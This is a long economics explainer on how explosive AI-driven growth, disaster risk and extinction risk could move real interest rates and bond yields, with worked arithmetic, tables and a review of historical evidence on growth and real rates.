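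The Euler equation also requires a high bond rate. The race makes consumption unusually low this year, so people expect it to grow quickly even if the breakthrough doesn't come. One-year rates of 9.85 and 16.34 per cent correspond to consumption growth of about 9 and 15 per cent (own arithmetic). The table shows Maresca's first-year interest rates, using probabilities based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and on forecasts from the site Metaculus.

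| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without the race, expected growth raises the thirty-year rate to between 5.7 and 7.2 per cent and hardly changes the one-year rate. Most of the race's effect comes as λ rises from 0 to 1, so whether wealth counts at all matters much more than how steeply it counts.

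Maresca concedes that a saving rate of 80 per cent is extreme and that real households would respond less. The more important weakness is the rule that only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If all wealth counted, including bonds, a bond would carry the same claim as a machine and would have to pay only the same return. The extra saving would then push that return below its normal 2.8 per cent, so the safe rate would fall instead of rising. This version seems no less realistic, since people who own government bonds can usually exchange them for shares, unless the breakthrough comes without warning.

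### Bondholders who miss the boom

Maresca's newer paper reaches the opposite conclusion. In its 2026 abstract, reproduced by Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent and the safe rate falls to nearly zero. In the same abstract, AI lowers yields at every maturity, though only slightly, even when people adopt it very fast. With θ = 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 11 per cent would imply a rate of about 12 per cent if everyone shared in it (own arithmetic).

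In the 2026 model, Andrews and Farboodi describe how AI may shift wealth towards households that invest in risky assets. The households that determine the price of safe bonds may get none of the capital gains, and their work may lose value, so their consumption can fall while total consumption rises. The boom then raises the return on shares, and their premium over the safe rate exceeds 20 per cent. A firm that wants to build a data centre with shareholders' money therefore has to offer more than 20 per cent a year, even though the government borrows at a rate close to zero.

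Shareholders could in principle borrow at a rate near zero and invest at over 20 per cent. If enough of them did so, the safe rate would rise. A gap this large can last only if shares are risky enough, or credit is tight enough, to discourage them.

Both of Maresca's papers assume AI that can replace most or all human workers, but they predict opposite effects on interest rates, mainly because they differ on who wants bonds. Rates rise in the 2025 model, where nobody wants bonds because they do not help in the race, and fall in the 2026 model, where people who are missing the boom want them. The other models divide in much the same way. Rates end up lower after the boom if owners keep their gains, as in Caballero's model, and rise if owners are retired and spend them.

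The safe rate also depends on how fully bondholders are excluded from growth. If they receive even a small fixed share of output, very fast growth eventually raises the rate they require. Suppose their own income starts at 70 per cent of output and shrinks by 2 per cent a year, while output grows by 30 per cent a year, and the government also gives them 5 per cent of output each year. In the first year the transfer makes little difference, and they would accept a rate of about 1 per cent. But the transfer grows with the economy. By the tenth year their total consumption is growing by 13 per cent a year and they would want a rate of 14 per cent. By the twentieth year they would want 29 per cent (own arithmetic, with θ = 1 and ρ at 1 per cent).

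Chen argues that transfers that waste much of the money do little good in an ordinary economy, but that after explosive growth in output even a very wasteful programme could compensate the people who lost. For the safe rate to stay near zero through decades of 30 per cent growth, bondholders would have to receive almost nothing from shares, wages, inheritance or the state.

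## Uncertain growth and the risk of extinction

Anyone who buys a thirty-year bond has to guess whether growth over its life will be closer to 2 or 30 per cent a year, and whether a catastrophe will interrupt that growth. The Ramsey rule takes the growth rate as known, so it leaves out both questions.

Uncertainty tends to lower the safe rate because a loss raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it. Suppose a household with θ = 2 has equal chances of consuming 20 per cent more or 20 per cent less next year. An extra dollar would be worth 0.69 times as much as today after a gain and 1.56 times as much after a loss. The average is 1.13 even though expected consumption is unchanged, so the household would accept a negative return on a safe bond (own arithmetic).

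Economists usually assume that the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The average value of an extra unit of consumption next year, relative to one now, is then e^(−ρ − θμ + ½θ²v), and the safe rate is

r = ρ + θμ − ½θ²v.

From here on, rates compound continuously unless stated otherwise, which makes this formula exact. With θ = 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the rate by 2 points. If growth also has a standard deviation of 10 points a year, v is 0.01 and the last term lowers the rate by 2 points.

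In calm times the variance term is tiny. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, puts the standard deviation of US consumption growth per person at 1.7 points between 1954 and 2004, which lowers the interest rate by 0.06 points when θ = 2 (own arithmetic). It would take far more risk to offset the effect of a boom on the rate. With θ = 2 and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 30 per cent a year gives a rate of 53.5 per cent. Lowering that to 2.9 per cent would require growth to have a standard deviation of about 50 points every year, so that in a third of all years consumption either fell by more than 21 per cent or more than doubled. German output growth had a standard deviation of 9 points between 1890 and 2004, a period that includes both world wars.

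Less risk is needed to lower the interest rate if people dislike risk much more than they dislike uneven consumption over time. With the recursive preferences described earlier, where γ measures risk aversion separately from θ, the variance term becomes ½[γ(1 + θ) − θ]v. At θ = 1 and 30 per cent growth, the standard deviation of growth that brings the rate down to 2.9 per cent is 70 percentage points if γ is 1, but 26 points if γ is 4 (own arithmetic).

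Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate affects long bonds more than short ones because the errors accumulate. If growth is constant but unknown, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and θ = 2, this uncertainty lowers the one-year rate by 0.2 points and the thirty-year yield by 5.4 points (own arithmetic).

That result depends heavily on the bell curve, which gives permanent decline the same weight as permanent boom, whereas forecasts about AI are lopsided. Chow and colleagues point out that news must raise the safe rate if it raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none, no matter how uncertain it leaves people. News can therefore lower the rate only if it lowers consumption in some futures.

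### Disasters that leave survivors

A small chance of a very bad outcome can lower the safe rate a great deal. If consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable when θ = 2. A 1 per cent yearly chance of such a fall raises the expected value of a dollar next year by 3 per cent, which lowers the safe rate by about 3 points. With θ = 4, the dollar becomes sixteen times as valuable and the rate falls by about 15 points.

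Barro used the twentieth-century history of 35 countries to estimate how likely such events are. He counted 60 episodes in which output per person fell by 15 per cent or more, mostly during the two world wars and the Great Depression. This implies a chance of 1.7 per cent a year for a given country, and the average fall was 29 per cent. In his model, θ and risk aversion are both 4. Without disasters, the model gives a safe rate of 12.7 per cent, which is the risk-free rate puzzle again. With disasters, the expected return on government bills is 3.5 per cent, and it falls below zero if the chance of disaster rises from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent a year.

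Government bills are not perfectly safe in this model. Barro assumes a 40 per cent chance that the government partly defaults in a disaster, usually by letting inflation erode the debt. In the countries for which he had data, bills earned a real 7.5 per cent a year during the Great Depression, while shares lost 15.3 per cent a year. But bills lost 9 per cent a year in the First World War and 18 per cent a year in the Second. Inflation-linked bonds would protect holders from default by inflation, but not from an outright refusal to pay. If the government never defaulted, the model's safe rate would be only about 1 per cent (own arithmetic from Barro's results).

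Barro thinks fear of disaster also explains why expected real interest rates in the United States were low during most of its wars, when heavy government borrowing should have raised them. For example, the expected real return on Treasury bills was about −5 per cent in 1943. Price controls probably hid some inflation, which complicates the comparison with peacetime rates.

Disaster risk may explain why safe rates are low in normal times, but it would not by itself keep them low in a boom. In Barro's calibration it lowers the safe rate by about nine percentage points whatever the growth rate. With θ = 4 and 30 per cent growth, the safe rate would still be nearly 100 per cent (own arithmetic). The risk of disaster would have to rise with growth. For the safe rate to stay at 3 per cent while consumption otherwise grew by 30 per cent a year, people would have to believe that consumption had an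 11 per cent chance of halving each year if θ is 2, or a 4 per cent chance if θ is 4 (own arithmetic, annual rates). A fast and unstable transition to advanced AI could conceivably seem that dangerous for a few years. A boom lasting decades is hard to reconcile with such a risk, since at 11 per cent a year the chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years is less than a third.

### When nobody is left to collect

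Extinction has the opposite effect, because a dollar lent to a world that ends is wasted. Let h be the yearly hazard, the chance that humanity dies out in a given year. Lenders receive their money only if they survive, so they value each later date by the probability of reaching it as well as by their impatience. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write this as a survival probability that multiplies the usual discount factor. With a constant hazard the product is e^(−(ρ + h)t), and the Ramsey rule becomes

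r = ρ + h + θg.

A hazard of 1 per cent a year adds one point to the rate, just as an extra point of impatience would.

Fear of disaster lowers the rate, while fear of extinction raises it, and the switch from one effect to the other is abrupt. The deeper a possible disaster, the more its survivors would want a safe bond, and the lower the rate. If consumption could fall to almost nothing, the formula would give a rate close to −100 per cent. But extinction leaves no survivors to want bonds. In the preface to *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen makes the related point that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero.

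A bond that defaults completely in a disaster is worth nothing to survivors, just as it would be if everyone had died. The next table therefore also varies how much of the bond's value the government pays. It gives the approximate change in the yield for a 1 per cent yearly chance of each event, with θ = 2 (own arithmetic).

| Event | Share of the bond that the government pays | Change in the yield |
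|---|---|---|
| Consumption halves | All | −3 points |
| Consumption halves | Half | −1 point |
| Consumption halves | A quarter | None |
| Consumption halves | Nothing | +1 point |
| Extinction | Nothing | +1 point |

The same ambiguity came up in an old argument about nuclear war. In 1988 Mehra and Prescott argued that if the disaster theory were right, real rates would have moved with the risk of nuclear war, for example around the Cuban missile crisis, but they had not. Barro replied that a higher risk of nuclear war makes both disaster and default more likely, so the theory gives no clear prediction for the rate.

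People who worry about AI often group extinction with other outcomes that can affect interest rates differently. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace asked machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If that 10 per cent were all extinction within thirty years, it would add 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. If it were instead a future in which people survive with little income and governments still honour their debts, it would lower the yield.

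The formula contains no term for how bad extinction would be. Growiec and Prettner use it to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. They compare 1.75 per cent growth for ever with 30 per cent growth and a one-off chance of immediate extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, a planner maximising everyone's well-being would accept a chance of up to 69 per cent if θ is 1, but only 0.2 per cent if θ is 1.5 and 0.0007 per cent if θ is 2. They follow an argument the economist Charles Jones made in 2024. When θ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so no amount of consumption can make up for a serious risk of extinction.

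This difference would hardly affect interest rates. A saver with θ = 2 might give up a large part of their income to avoid a 1 per cent chance of extinction, while a saver with θ = 1 might gladly accept it, but both would require one extra percentage point of interest. Bonds do not insure anyone against extinction, so this extra interest depends only on the probability of extinction.

The real interest rate responds to extinction risk even in models where it does not respond to growth. Chow and colleagues note that it would still rise with extinction risk if new goods kept marginal utility high, or if people cared only about how much better off they were than others. It would also rise under recursive preferences.

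How much the hazard of extinction raises the interest rate depends on whether production still needs workers. If it does, people who fear extinction invest less, machines become scarcer, and the return on them rises. With θ = 1, ρ at 1 per cent and 2 per cent growth, a hazard of 2 per cent a year would eventually lower investment from 29 to 23 per cent of output (own arithmetic, with capital's share at a third and depreciation at 5 per cent). If machines can do all the work and the return on them is 30 per cent however many there are, the hazard slows growth without changing the interest rate, and a hazard of 5 per cent a year would lower growth from 29 to 24 per cent.

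The hazard might also grow with the economy. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, advanced AI runs the economy and ignores the dangers that growth creates, and the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point each time log consumption rises by 1, then at 30 per cent growth it reaches 2.6 per cent a year after ten years and 7.9 per cent after thirty. That would add about 4 points to a thirty-year yield, on top of the effect of growth itself (own arithmetic).

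Chen adds extinction risk to the model of a sudden leap in AI described earlier, in which households partly hedge against the leap by buying AI shares. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leap and no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one leap in five ends in extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The gap narrows because shares pay nothing after extinction, which makes AI shares less valuable as a hedge.

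In the earlier calculation from Chen's parameters, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leap lowered the safe rate from 12.8 to 10.4 per cent. The rate is 11.1 per cent if one leap in five ends in extinction and 13.9 per cent if every leap does. Fear of losing out and fear of extinction offset each other when about 68 per cent of leaps are fatal (own arithmetic, annual rates). Below that share, fear of losing out has the larger effect, and the safe rate is lower than it would be without AI.

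### Pricing a long bond when the future has branches

Most people who take explosive growth seriously do not expect it for certain, so the rates derived for a known boom have to be combined with the rates that would hold without one. The natural method is to work out what a bond would be worth in each scenario and average those values by probability. If scenario i has probability pᵢ and an average safe rate of Rᵢ over the next T years, a bond that pays one unit after T years is worth

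P = Σ pᵢ × e^(−RᵢT),

and its yield is −ln(P)/T.

Suppose the safe rate is normally 2 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a growth boom raises it to 31 per cent after ten years and keeps it there. One unit paid in thirty years is worth e^(−0.6), or 0.549, today without the boom and e^(−0.2 − 6.2), or 0.0017, with it. The probability-weighted average is 0.439, so a thirty-year bond yields 2.74 per cent.

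This rise is surprisingly small for a one-in-five chance of interest rates seven times the record. If the boom were certain, the thirty-year yield would be 21.3 per cent. The second column of the table gives the correct yield, and the third gives the average of the two scenarios' yields, which a reader might be tempted to use instead (own arithmetic).

| Chance of the boom | Thirty-year yield | Average of the two yields |
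|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| 100% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

The yield stays low because the bond is already almost worthless in the boom scenario. A 20 per cent chance of losing everything should lower the bond's price by only 20 per cent, which is a small change in yield when spread over thirty years.

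This gives a ceiling. The boom scenario cannot contribute less than zero to the price, so if the boom has probability p and the yield without it is r₀, then P is at least (1 − p) × e^(−r₀T). Taking logarithms and dividing by T,

yield ≤ r₀ − ln(1 − p)/T.

However high rates go in the boom, the yield on a T-year bond can rise by at most −ln(1 − p)/T, where p is the chance that the boom begins before the bond matures. For a thirty-year bond, the limit is 0.74 percentage points if p is 20 per cent and 2.3 points if p is 50 per cent. The table gives the limit for other cases (own arithmetic).

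| Chance of the boom | Five-year bond | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The thirty-year yield in the example is already so close to its ceiling that the size of the boom hardly affects it. If rates jumped to 15 per cent instead of 31 per cent after year ten, the yield would be 2.68 per cent instead of 2.74. Whether θ is 1 or 2 greatly affects interest rates during a boom but has almost no effect on the yield on a long bond before it.

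The risk of extinction raises the yield by the full amount of the same ceiling, because the bond is worth nothing if extinction occurs. If the chance of extinction before the bond matures is p, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T. With a constant hazard h, p is 1 − e^(−hT) and the yield rises by h, which is the one-for-one effect derived above. A 20 per cent chance of a boom and a separate 10 per cent chance of extinction together leave a 70 per cent chance of an ordinary future, so the yield can rise by at most 1.2 percentage points.

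A boom can at most reduce a bond's value to zero, but there is no such limit on how much a disaster with survivors can raise it. If the first example also includes a 5 per cent chance that bondholders will have half the consumption they would otherwise have had in thirty years, while the government still pays in full, then with θ = 2 the bond is worth four times as much to them in that future. The yield falls from 2.74 to 2.17 per cent, so a 5 per cent chance of disaster removes more than three quarters of the effect of a 20 per cent chance of a boom (own arithmetic).

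The ceiling also rests on the assumption that expecting a boom does not change how much people spend before it arrives. In Maresca's model of a race for AI labour, households cut their spending at once, and interest rates rise by several points even in years when no boom arrives. In the more familiar response, people who expect to be rich spend more today, which makes an extra dollar today less valuable to them and keeps the yield further below the ceiling.

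### Averaging prices or averaging returns

Averaging the future values of an investment seems as reasonable as averaging the bond's present values, but it gives a higher interest rate, so the choice between them may look arbitrary. Suppose the interest rate will be either 1 or 5 per cent for the next hundred years, with equal chances. One unit payable in a hundred years is worth 0.368 today in the first case and 0.0067 in the second. The average is 0.187, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 per cent. One unit invested today, with interest reinvested, will grow to 2.7 units in the first case and 148 in the second. The average is 75.6, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3 per cent (own arithmetic).

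This puzzle is named after the economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier, and it arose in the debate about how to value the distant damage from climate change. They later resolved it together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman 2010). According to the paper, the conflict disappears once people choose their consumption with the uncertainty in mind. The probabilities then need adjusting for risk, so that a scenario gets more weight if a dollar is worth more to people in it. A dollar is worth little to someone who has earned 5 per cent for a hundred years, so the 148 units should get much less weight than their probability suggests.

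After this adjustment both methods give the same answer, and the discount rate falls towards its lowest possible value as the horizon lengthens. This happens because present values in high-rate scenarios approach zero, so those scenarios hardly affect the average. In the example, the rate is close to 1 per cent for a payment in a hundred years and would be closer still for one in a thousand.

The present-value method is also the direct way to value a bond, since a bond has a price today. Weighting each scenario by its probability is good enough if people don't suddenly become richer or poorer when they learn which scenario has come true. If news of a boom makes bondholders rich overnight, the boom's weight should be smaller than its probability. If the news instead tells them that machines will replace them, the weight should be larger than the probability.

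### Short bonds, long bonds and forward rates

In the first example, the ten-year yield is exactly 2 per cent because nothing changes before year ten. The boom affects only later years, and forward rates show which ones. The table divides the thirty years into shorter periods (own arithmetic).

| Part of the thirty years | Forward rate |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 2.0% |
| Years 11 to 15 | 5.3% |
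| Years 16 to 20 | 2.9% |
| Years 21 to 30 | 2.1% |

When the boom might start, the forward rate is 7.8 per cent, the probability-weighted average of 2 and 31 per cent. It then falls quickly, even though the boom, if it comes, continues. By year 20, a payment is worth so little in the boom scenario that almost all of its price comes from the ordinary scenario, where the rate is 2 per cent. Gollier and Weitzman describe the same decline towards the lowest possible rate, but here it takes only a decade.

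The longest-term bond yields are a poor indicator of a boom that might start in ten years, and short-term yields can't reflect it either. The effect is clearest in forward rates for the few years after the boom might begin.

Nobody knows when the boom will start. If it has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, the hump in forward rates spreads out into a small rise at every maturity, and the thirty-year yield is 2.88 per cent (own arithmetic). A 1 per cent yearly hazard of extinction would produce nearly the same yield, 3 per cent, so it is hard to distinguish a possible boom from a risk of extinction using yields alone.

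The calculations use bonds that pay everything at maturity, whereas TIPS also pay interest before then, some of it before any boom. A TIPS in the first example would lose about 15 per cent of its price instead of 20, but its yield would rise by about the same amount (own arithmetic). The term premium is a greater complication. A one-in-five chance of a boom would move the yield by 0.74 percentage points, which is similar to the 0.6-point rise in the ten-year TIPS yield between May and September 2026.

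### Do people save less when they expect to die sooner?

The effect of extinction risk on interest rates depends on people saving less when they doubt they will live to spend the money. Chow and colleagues collected the evidence, most of which concerns an individual's risk of dying early.

Two of the studies come from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the earlier arrival of a new AIDS treatment in some places than in others. Where people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave accurate information about life expectancy to people who had been too pessimistic about it, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Because the researchers controlled who received the information, this result is hard to explain except by a change in beliefs.

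Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60 years. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Education is a form of investment, but a diagnosis can also affect mood, health and plans, so the effect on saving alone could be smaller. In US survey data, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people pessimistic about their own survival saved less, after controlling for risk preferences, cognitive ability and social background.

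These findings are consistent with the theory, but none of them measures an interest rate. One Malawian farmer who saves more does not change the world's supply of savings. The risk of extinction should also reduce saving by more than an equal risk of one's own death. A parent with a fatal illness may still buy bonds for the children, but that reason to save disappears if the children would die too. Growiec and Prettner add that people may dread human extinction more than their own death, since having children is a partial hedge against the latter.

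Evidence on threats to whole populations is scarcer. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that a sudden fall in maternal deaths in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953 raised schooling by 3 per cent for each additional year of life expectancy.

The closest thing to a test of how extinction risk affects saving comes from the Cold War, and the results conflict. Slemrod (1990) compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found tentative signs that countries where more people feared nuclear war saved less. But Chow and colleagues report that Slemrod (1982) and Russett, Cowden and others (1994) found higher private saving in the United States in periods of greater nuclear fear. They report the same positive link in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans by Russett and Slemrod (1993). That last summary is doubtful, because the study's title refers to "diminished expectations of nuclear war and increased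 personal savings", which suggests the opposite.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the fear. The American studies compared saving with opinion polls and with the "doomsday clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe. Barro considered using the clock but decided against it, because he thought it was always set as if a tough foreign policy were dangerous and disarmament were safe. In 1984, for example, the clock stood at three minutes to midnight, shortly after Ronald Reagan had begun what Barro regarded as a successful confrontation with the Soviet Union.

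Even a reliable measure would not settle the matter, because a nuclear war might leave many survivors. Some people may have spent their money because they expected to die, while others may have stocked up because they expected to survive. The theory predicts less saving from the first group and more from the second, so a correlation in either direction would fit it.

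## Growth and real rates in past data

Records of growth and interest rates go back well over a century, so economists can check whether real rates have been higher when growth was faster. Studies of the longest records mostly found a weak link or none, but Chow and colleagues, using a different measure of the real rate, found a clear one.

### Long records, weak links

Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, assembled a series of short-term US interest rates from the nineteenth century onwards, using commercial paper for the early decades and the Federal Reserve's policy rate for recent ones. They subtracted estimated inflation and found only a modest relationship between the resulting real rate and growth. According to Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, the only systematic relationship that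 study found was that the US rate never differed for long from the rate in the rest of the world.

Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2017) used a wider sample in *Why So Low for So Long?*, covering 19 countries since 1870. Real rates moved with growth and demography as theory predicts in some periods, especially the last thirty years of the data, but these relationships did not hold over the full sample. Rates shifted more clearly when countries changed their monetary system. Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compared slow movements in the US safe rate between 1890 and 2016 with more than twenty possible causes. Demographic measures had the strongest association with the rate, and productivity growth did not have the positive correlation that the Ramsey rule predicts.

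These samples cover many years but contain few independent observations. A comparison of decades between 1890 and 2016 has only about twelve data points, and US growth per person stayed close to 2 per cent for most of that time. Suppose the Ramsey rule holds exactly, and that from decade to decade changes in growth typically move the real rate by 0.5 percentage points, while wars, inflation and measurement errors typically move it by 3. The correlation between growth and the real rate would then be only 0.16, and a researcher with twelve decades of data would find a negative correlation about three times in ten (own arithmetic).

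A second problem is that two series that both wander without returning to a fixed level can move together for decades by chance. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that the real rate wanders in this way, which makes any correlation with growth, positive or negative, harder to trust.

### Seven centuries of falling rates

Rogoff and his co-authors tried to get around the shortage of data by going back to 1311. Their series uses yields on long-term government debt that investors bought voluntarily, with an average maturity of just over ten years. Over seven centuries, the real rate fell by about 1.7 percentage points per century. When a war or crisis pushed it away from this trend, half of the gap usually closed within one to three years.

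Economic growth rose as real rates fell. By the estimates Davidson used, world output grew ten times as fast shortly after 1900 as around 1400. Part of the increase came from faster population growth, but annual growth in output per person also rose, by perhaps 1.5 percentage points in the countries that industrialised. With θ = 1, this should have raised real rates by about 1.5 points. Instead they fell by 1.7 points a century, or 8.5 points between 1400 and 1900 (own arithmetic). Rogoff and colleagues conclude that for most of history real rates have moved in the opposite direction to both output and population growth, and they doubt that slower growth is the main reason real rates have fallen in recent decades.

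Growth could have pushed real rates up even though they fell over time, because other forces could have been stronger. The paper suggests several, including more liquid bond markets, lower default risk, and greater patience as the world became wealthier. Default risk could explain a large part of the early rates. A lender who charged a king 8 per cent and faced a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything could expect a return of only 2.6 per cent (own arithmetic).

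The lack of a change in the trend is harder to explain. If growth per person rose by 1.5 points during the nineteenth century and θ was 1, the real rate should have fallen by only 0.2 points instead of 1.7. Rogoff and his co-authors tested for breaks in the trend and found consistent evidence only for breaks at the Black Death and at the financial crisis of 1557, when three large states defaulted at once. The evidence for a break in 1914 or 1981 was much weaker. A gradual change would be harder to detect, and an unusually fast fall in default risk could have hidden it, but the data from the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence that growth raises rates.

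In a follow-up, *Rethinking Short-Term Real Interest Rates and Term Spreads Using Very Long-Run Data*, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2025) report that short-term rates also return fairly quickly to a long-run trend. They therefore dispute the common view that the neutral rate has been permanently lower since the 2008 financial crisis.

### Why the measure of the real rate matters

The yield on an ordinary government bond includes compensation for expected inflation and the chance of default. Chow and colleagues argue that the older studies handled both badly.

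Researchers usually estimate expected inflation with a rule that predicts next year's inflation from this year's, updating its coefficients as they move through the data. Suppose that in calm times investors expect 3 per cent inflation and want a 3 per cent real return, so bonds yield 6 per cent. Then an oil shock leads them to expect 5 per cent inflation and slower growth, and the real rate falls to 2 per cent. Bonds now yield 7 per cent. A rule based on the calm years still predicts 3 per cent inflation, so the researcher records a rise in the real rate to 4 per cent, even though the true rate fell with growth.

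Errors unrelated to growth make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In the 1970s, however, the errors were correlated with growth, because inflation surprises coincided with slower growth.

Default risk can also reverse the sign of the measured relationship between growth and real rates. When a country's prospects worsen, investors expect slower growth and demand a higher yield to compensate for the risk of default. Without an adjustment for default, bad news about growth then appears to raise the safe rate. Chow and colleagues found that some adjustment was essential to their results, and they suspect that the same problem affects the seven-century series, where rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic wars. Later work by Rogoff and his co-authors uses a better measure of expected inflation, and the falling trend appears under several ways of constructing that measure, so the criticism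 about default is now the more important one.

Inflation-linked bonds avoid the first problem. Chow and colleagues collected yields on them from 14 countries. For a larger sample, they took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same period. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which covers 89 countries and also asks about growth in GDP and consumption.

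The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose for each additional point of expected growth. Where a cell has two numbers, they are the results for consumption and GDP, with the smaller number first.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation | Variation in rates explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of rates and growth forecasts | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.19 | 1 to 27% |
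| Change since the previous survey | 0.50 and 0.99 | 0.23 and 0.42 | 1 to 6% |
| Change over two years | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.28 and 0.33 | 1 to 5% |
| Change over five years | 0.40 and 0.63 | 0.82 and 0.89 | 3 to 10% |

All the slopes are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5 per cent level. The twelve that compare changes average 0.53. If nothing else affected the relationship, this average would be an estimate of θ, and it is far below most estimates from household behaviour.

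One reason the estimated slope could be too low is that a survey of professional forecasters is an imperfect guide to what investors expect. If half of the variance in the forecasts were noise, a true slope of 1 would be estimated as 0.5.

The adjustment for default may push the estimate the other way. Chow and colleagues estimated each country's chance of default within ten years as 1 − e^(−10S/0.4), where S is the yearly price of insurance against default and lenders are assumed to recover 60 per cent of their money. They then subtracted the yearly equivalent from the bond's yield. If insurance costs 2 per cent a year, the estimated chance is 39 per cent, or about 5 per cent a year. But a lender who recovers 60 per cent loses only 2 per cent a year on average, so the subtraction is about three percentage points too large (own arithmetic). Insurance usually costs more when growth prospects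 worsen, so this error lowers the measured safe rate most when expected growth is low, which makes the slope look steeper. The results keep the same sign and remain significant when only the price of insurance is subtracted, although their size might depend on this choice.

Other forces account for most of the movement in real rates. In the comparisons of changes, expected growth explains at most 10 per cent of it. This low share matters more when inferring growth from rates than when predicting rates from growth. With a slope of 0.53 and 5 per cent of the variation explained, a one-point rise in the real rate goes with a rise of only about 0.1 points in the growth forecast (own arithmetic).

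A second comparison uses actual growth. Chow and colleagues plotted yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields came before faster growth. For the United States, the ten-year plot can include at most 14 starting years, from 1999 to 2012, which together cover barely more than two separate decades (own arithmetic). Yields and growth also both drifted down over this period as populations aged. Chow and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the evidence correlational. They also planned to use announcements of new patents to separate changes in growth expectations from other influences, but that part of the 2023 draft was unfinished.

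The numbers above come from that draft. Andrews and Farboodi write that the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. They attribute the difference from the older studies to the use of shorter-term interest rates, different estimates of inflation, or both.

### Separating growth from other causes

Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, ask how much of a fall in interest rates came from growth. They divide each change in a country's long-run real rate into three parts: a change in expected growth, a change in uncertainty, and "pure discounting", which covers any other reason investors accept a lower return. They measure expected growth with long-run forecasts from Consensus Economics and uncertainty with option prices, and treat the remainder as pure discounting.

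Share prices offer a way to check the remainder. Suppose the real rate is 3 per cent, shareholders require a return 4 points higher, and dividends grow by 2 per cent a year. Shares then cost 1/(0.03 + 0.04 − 0.02), or 20 times their dividends. If growth and the real rate both fall by one point, shares still cost 20 times their dividends. If only the real rate falls by one point, they cost 25 times their dividends. A fall in rates that comes from pure discounting should therefore raise share prices much more than one that comes from slower growth.

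In the large rich economies, the total fall in a country's long-run real rate between 1990 and 2023 had almost no relationship with the change in its share valuations. The part of the fall attributed to pure discounting, which is estimated without share prices, explained about 80 per cent of the differences between countries in how much valuations changed. In the United States, pure discounting accounted for 35 per cent of the fall in the real rate, and slower expected growth and greater uncertainty together accounted for the other 65 per cent.

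That is a larger role for fundamentals than the seven-century data suggest, and it matches the usual explanation of recent decades. Maurice Obstfeld of the Peterson Institute lists lower productivity growth among the main reasons real rates fell after the 1980s, along with demographic change, corporate market power and a shortage of safe assets. In Rachel's model, the neutral rate in advanced economies fell by about five points from 1970, and slower productivity growth accounts for 2.15 points of that, or a little over two fifths.

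But the result depends on whether investors shared the growth forecasts, and on the model that turns those forecasts into interest rates. Rachel also shows that if people had foreseen the slowdown in growth, rates would have started to fall long before it began. In the version he prefers, each change comes as a surprise and rates fall faster. A study that compares growth and rates in the same decade could therefore miss a strong link if people saw the change coming.

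### Countries that grew by 10 per cent a year

The fastest sustained growth on record was in East Asia. Japan's economy grew by roughly 9 per cent a year between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, South Korea's by 8 or 9 per cent for about three decades from the 1960s, and China's by nearly 10 per cent between 1980 and 2010. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1 per cent, consumption growth of 10 per cent implies a real rate of 11 per cent. Savers in these countries earned far less. In Japan in the 1960s and China in the 2000s, interest on bank deposits barely kept up with consumer prices.

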